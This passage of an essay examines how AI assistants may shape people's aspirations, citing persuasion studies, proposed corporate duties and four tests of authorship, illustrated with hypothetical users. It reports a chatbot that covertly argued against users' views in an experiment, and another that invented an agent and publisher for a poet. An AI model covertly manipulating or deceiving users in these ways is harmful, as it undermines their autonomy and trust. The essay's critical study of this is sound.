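An AI might influence someone's aspirations by dropping hints for months or by openly arguing for one future. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared these methods for an opinion on economic policy. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion whenever the subject came up. The other two had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

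The researchers conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to have them. But aspirants don't need to be forced. Amina started the conversation herself to ask what she should do with her life, so she is closer to the people whose opinions moved a lot. The result for covert hints may not apply to her or Karim either, because a chatbot user may rarely mention economic policy, while Karim talks about himself every night.

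Other experiments suggest that open persuasion by AI is powerful. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the experts chose the topic, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. With coaching, the experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a children's charity, so it can change what people do as well as what they say. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate change in opinion remained a month after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

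Acquiring a value is much harder than agreeing with a policy or giving money once. An AI could convince Amina in ten minutes that nursing is a fine profession, but that would give her only the belief. The rest of valuing nursing would take years of training and practice. The belief still matters, because it could determine which training she starts.

### Parents, teachers and advertisers

One reply is that nobody's aspirations were ever entirely their own. Lang points out that advertisers, political campaigns, social media, friends and family influence us all the time, often without our consent and without the benefits of an adviser that works from our own values. Schiller and colleagues go further, arguing that people become who they are through their relationships with parents, teachers, friends and others, so there is no untouched self for an AI to corrupt.

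The people around us can also be a narrow source of ideas. In *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning* (2026), educators said that students often knew only the jobs they had seen in their families, schools and immediate communities. If everyone Amina knows works in a warehouse or a shop, an AI that describes thirty other occupations gives her more to aspire to. The educators also worried that AI might narrow students' options or hurry their decisions, and wanted it to offer several possibilities that students could explore and reconsider.

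This reply works against the view that influence is wrong in itself, but it doesn't show that influence from an AI is harmless. Amina's mother may badly want her to be a nurse, much like the partners in the Pygmalion phenomenon, but Amina knows this and can allow for it. She can see how her mother's own choices turned out, and her aunt may disagree. Parents also want different things, so a town has variety even when each family is narrow. Lang hopes that many personal assistants will give similar protection. That depends on how much the assistants differ, and those with different names may run on the same few models.

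Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, and proposes three duties for the companies and institutions that use AI in life-changing decisions:

- Existential honesty requires them to make clear what a prediction can't settle, which values lie behind it and which alternatives it makes less visible. The careers website would have to explain that its 91 per cent says nothing about whether Amina would find nursing worthwhile.
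- Ecological rationality requires them to fit guidance to people's circumstances. A student with a school counsellor and two graduate parents can treat the ranking as one opinion among several, but for Amina it may be the only map she has.
- Counterfactual reparation requires them to keep other paths open and to help people return to those paths if the recommended one fails. They would keep records of the assumptions behind their advice and offer second chances.

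Existential honesty is the easiest of these to put into practice, because it mostly needs better wording. Ecological rationality is more awkward, because the people who gain most from an AI's guidance may be those least able to question it, and withdrawing it would hurt them too. For example, the participants in *Letters from Future Self* who particularly valued the AI's conversation had no career advisers in their own networks. Counterfactual reparation would be the hardest to enforce. If Amina leaves nursing at 24, nobody can say with confidence what she would have done without the website, and Ji doesn't explain how to decide how much the company owes her.

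### Tests of authorship

Ji's duties apply to companies, but Amina also needs some way to tell whether an aspiration is hers. The obvious method is to ask what she would have wanted without the AI. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) included a similar question for students who had written a career plan with AI: how different would the plan have been without it? Few people can answer that reliably. Four easier questions give indirect evidence:

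1. Can she explain what she hopes for, and why, without the AI?
2. Has she met other versions of it, in people or in works that the AI didn't choose for her?
3. Did she know that the AI was influencing her, and whose interests it served?
4. Can she drop the aspiration if she wants to?

To answer the first question, Amina could try explaining her plan to a friend with her phone in another room. Her explanation needn't be polished, since Jane would stumble too. But Jane could describe a moment in a symphony that puzzled her and say what she still doesn't understand. If Amina can only repeat the assistant's paragraph about why nursing would mean so much to her, she is like Alcibiades, who could repeat Socrates's arguments without living by them.

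To compare the AI's picture with other versions of the aspiration, she might spend a day with a nurse who is tired of the job, and another with a paramedic or a youth worker. A list of alternatives from the same assistant would be weaker evidence, because the assistant would have chosen and described them all. This test is also the most demanding, and it is hardest for people with the fewest contacts, so schools could help a lot by arranging visits.

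Knowing about an influence doesn't reliably protect people from it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. Warning them that it would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by about 9 points on average. The arguments seemed to work mainly because they offered evidence, so perhaps people had no good reason to resist. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for politics. Even if a warning didn't change the conversation, it would give Amina a reason to check the plan with someone else afterwards. Karim, too, might reconsider being a private person if he remembered that the company earns more when he stays at home.

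Amina is able to drop her aspiration if she can tell the assistant she has lost interest in nursing and it then stops bringing nursing up. She could also take a month away from the assistant and see whether she still thinks about hospitals. If her interest disappeared within a week, the assistant may have been mostly responsible for sustaining it. But Jane might also have lost interest in music after a month without her teacher, and her aspiration was her own. Early on, fading interest shows only that someone still needs support, but after two years it is a worse sign.

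The four questions can have different answers for different parts of the same hope. The security guard in Guangdong wrote poems before the chatbot promised him anything, and he presumably knew other poets' work from his reading. He could probably have explained what poetry meant to him, and he could have stopped. So his wish to write does well on all four questions. His hope of signing a contract does badly, because it depended on an agent and a publisher that existed only in the chatbot's messages.

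An aspiration that began as an AI's suggestion can still become a person's own. Amina might first hear of nursing from the assistant, then spend a summer helping in a care home, argue about it with her aunt and find something in the work that wasn't in any plan. By then it would matter very little who suggested nursing. These questions also apply to human influence. Many people who went into medicine to please their parents would have failed several of them at 18, and some came to love medicine anyway.
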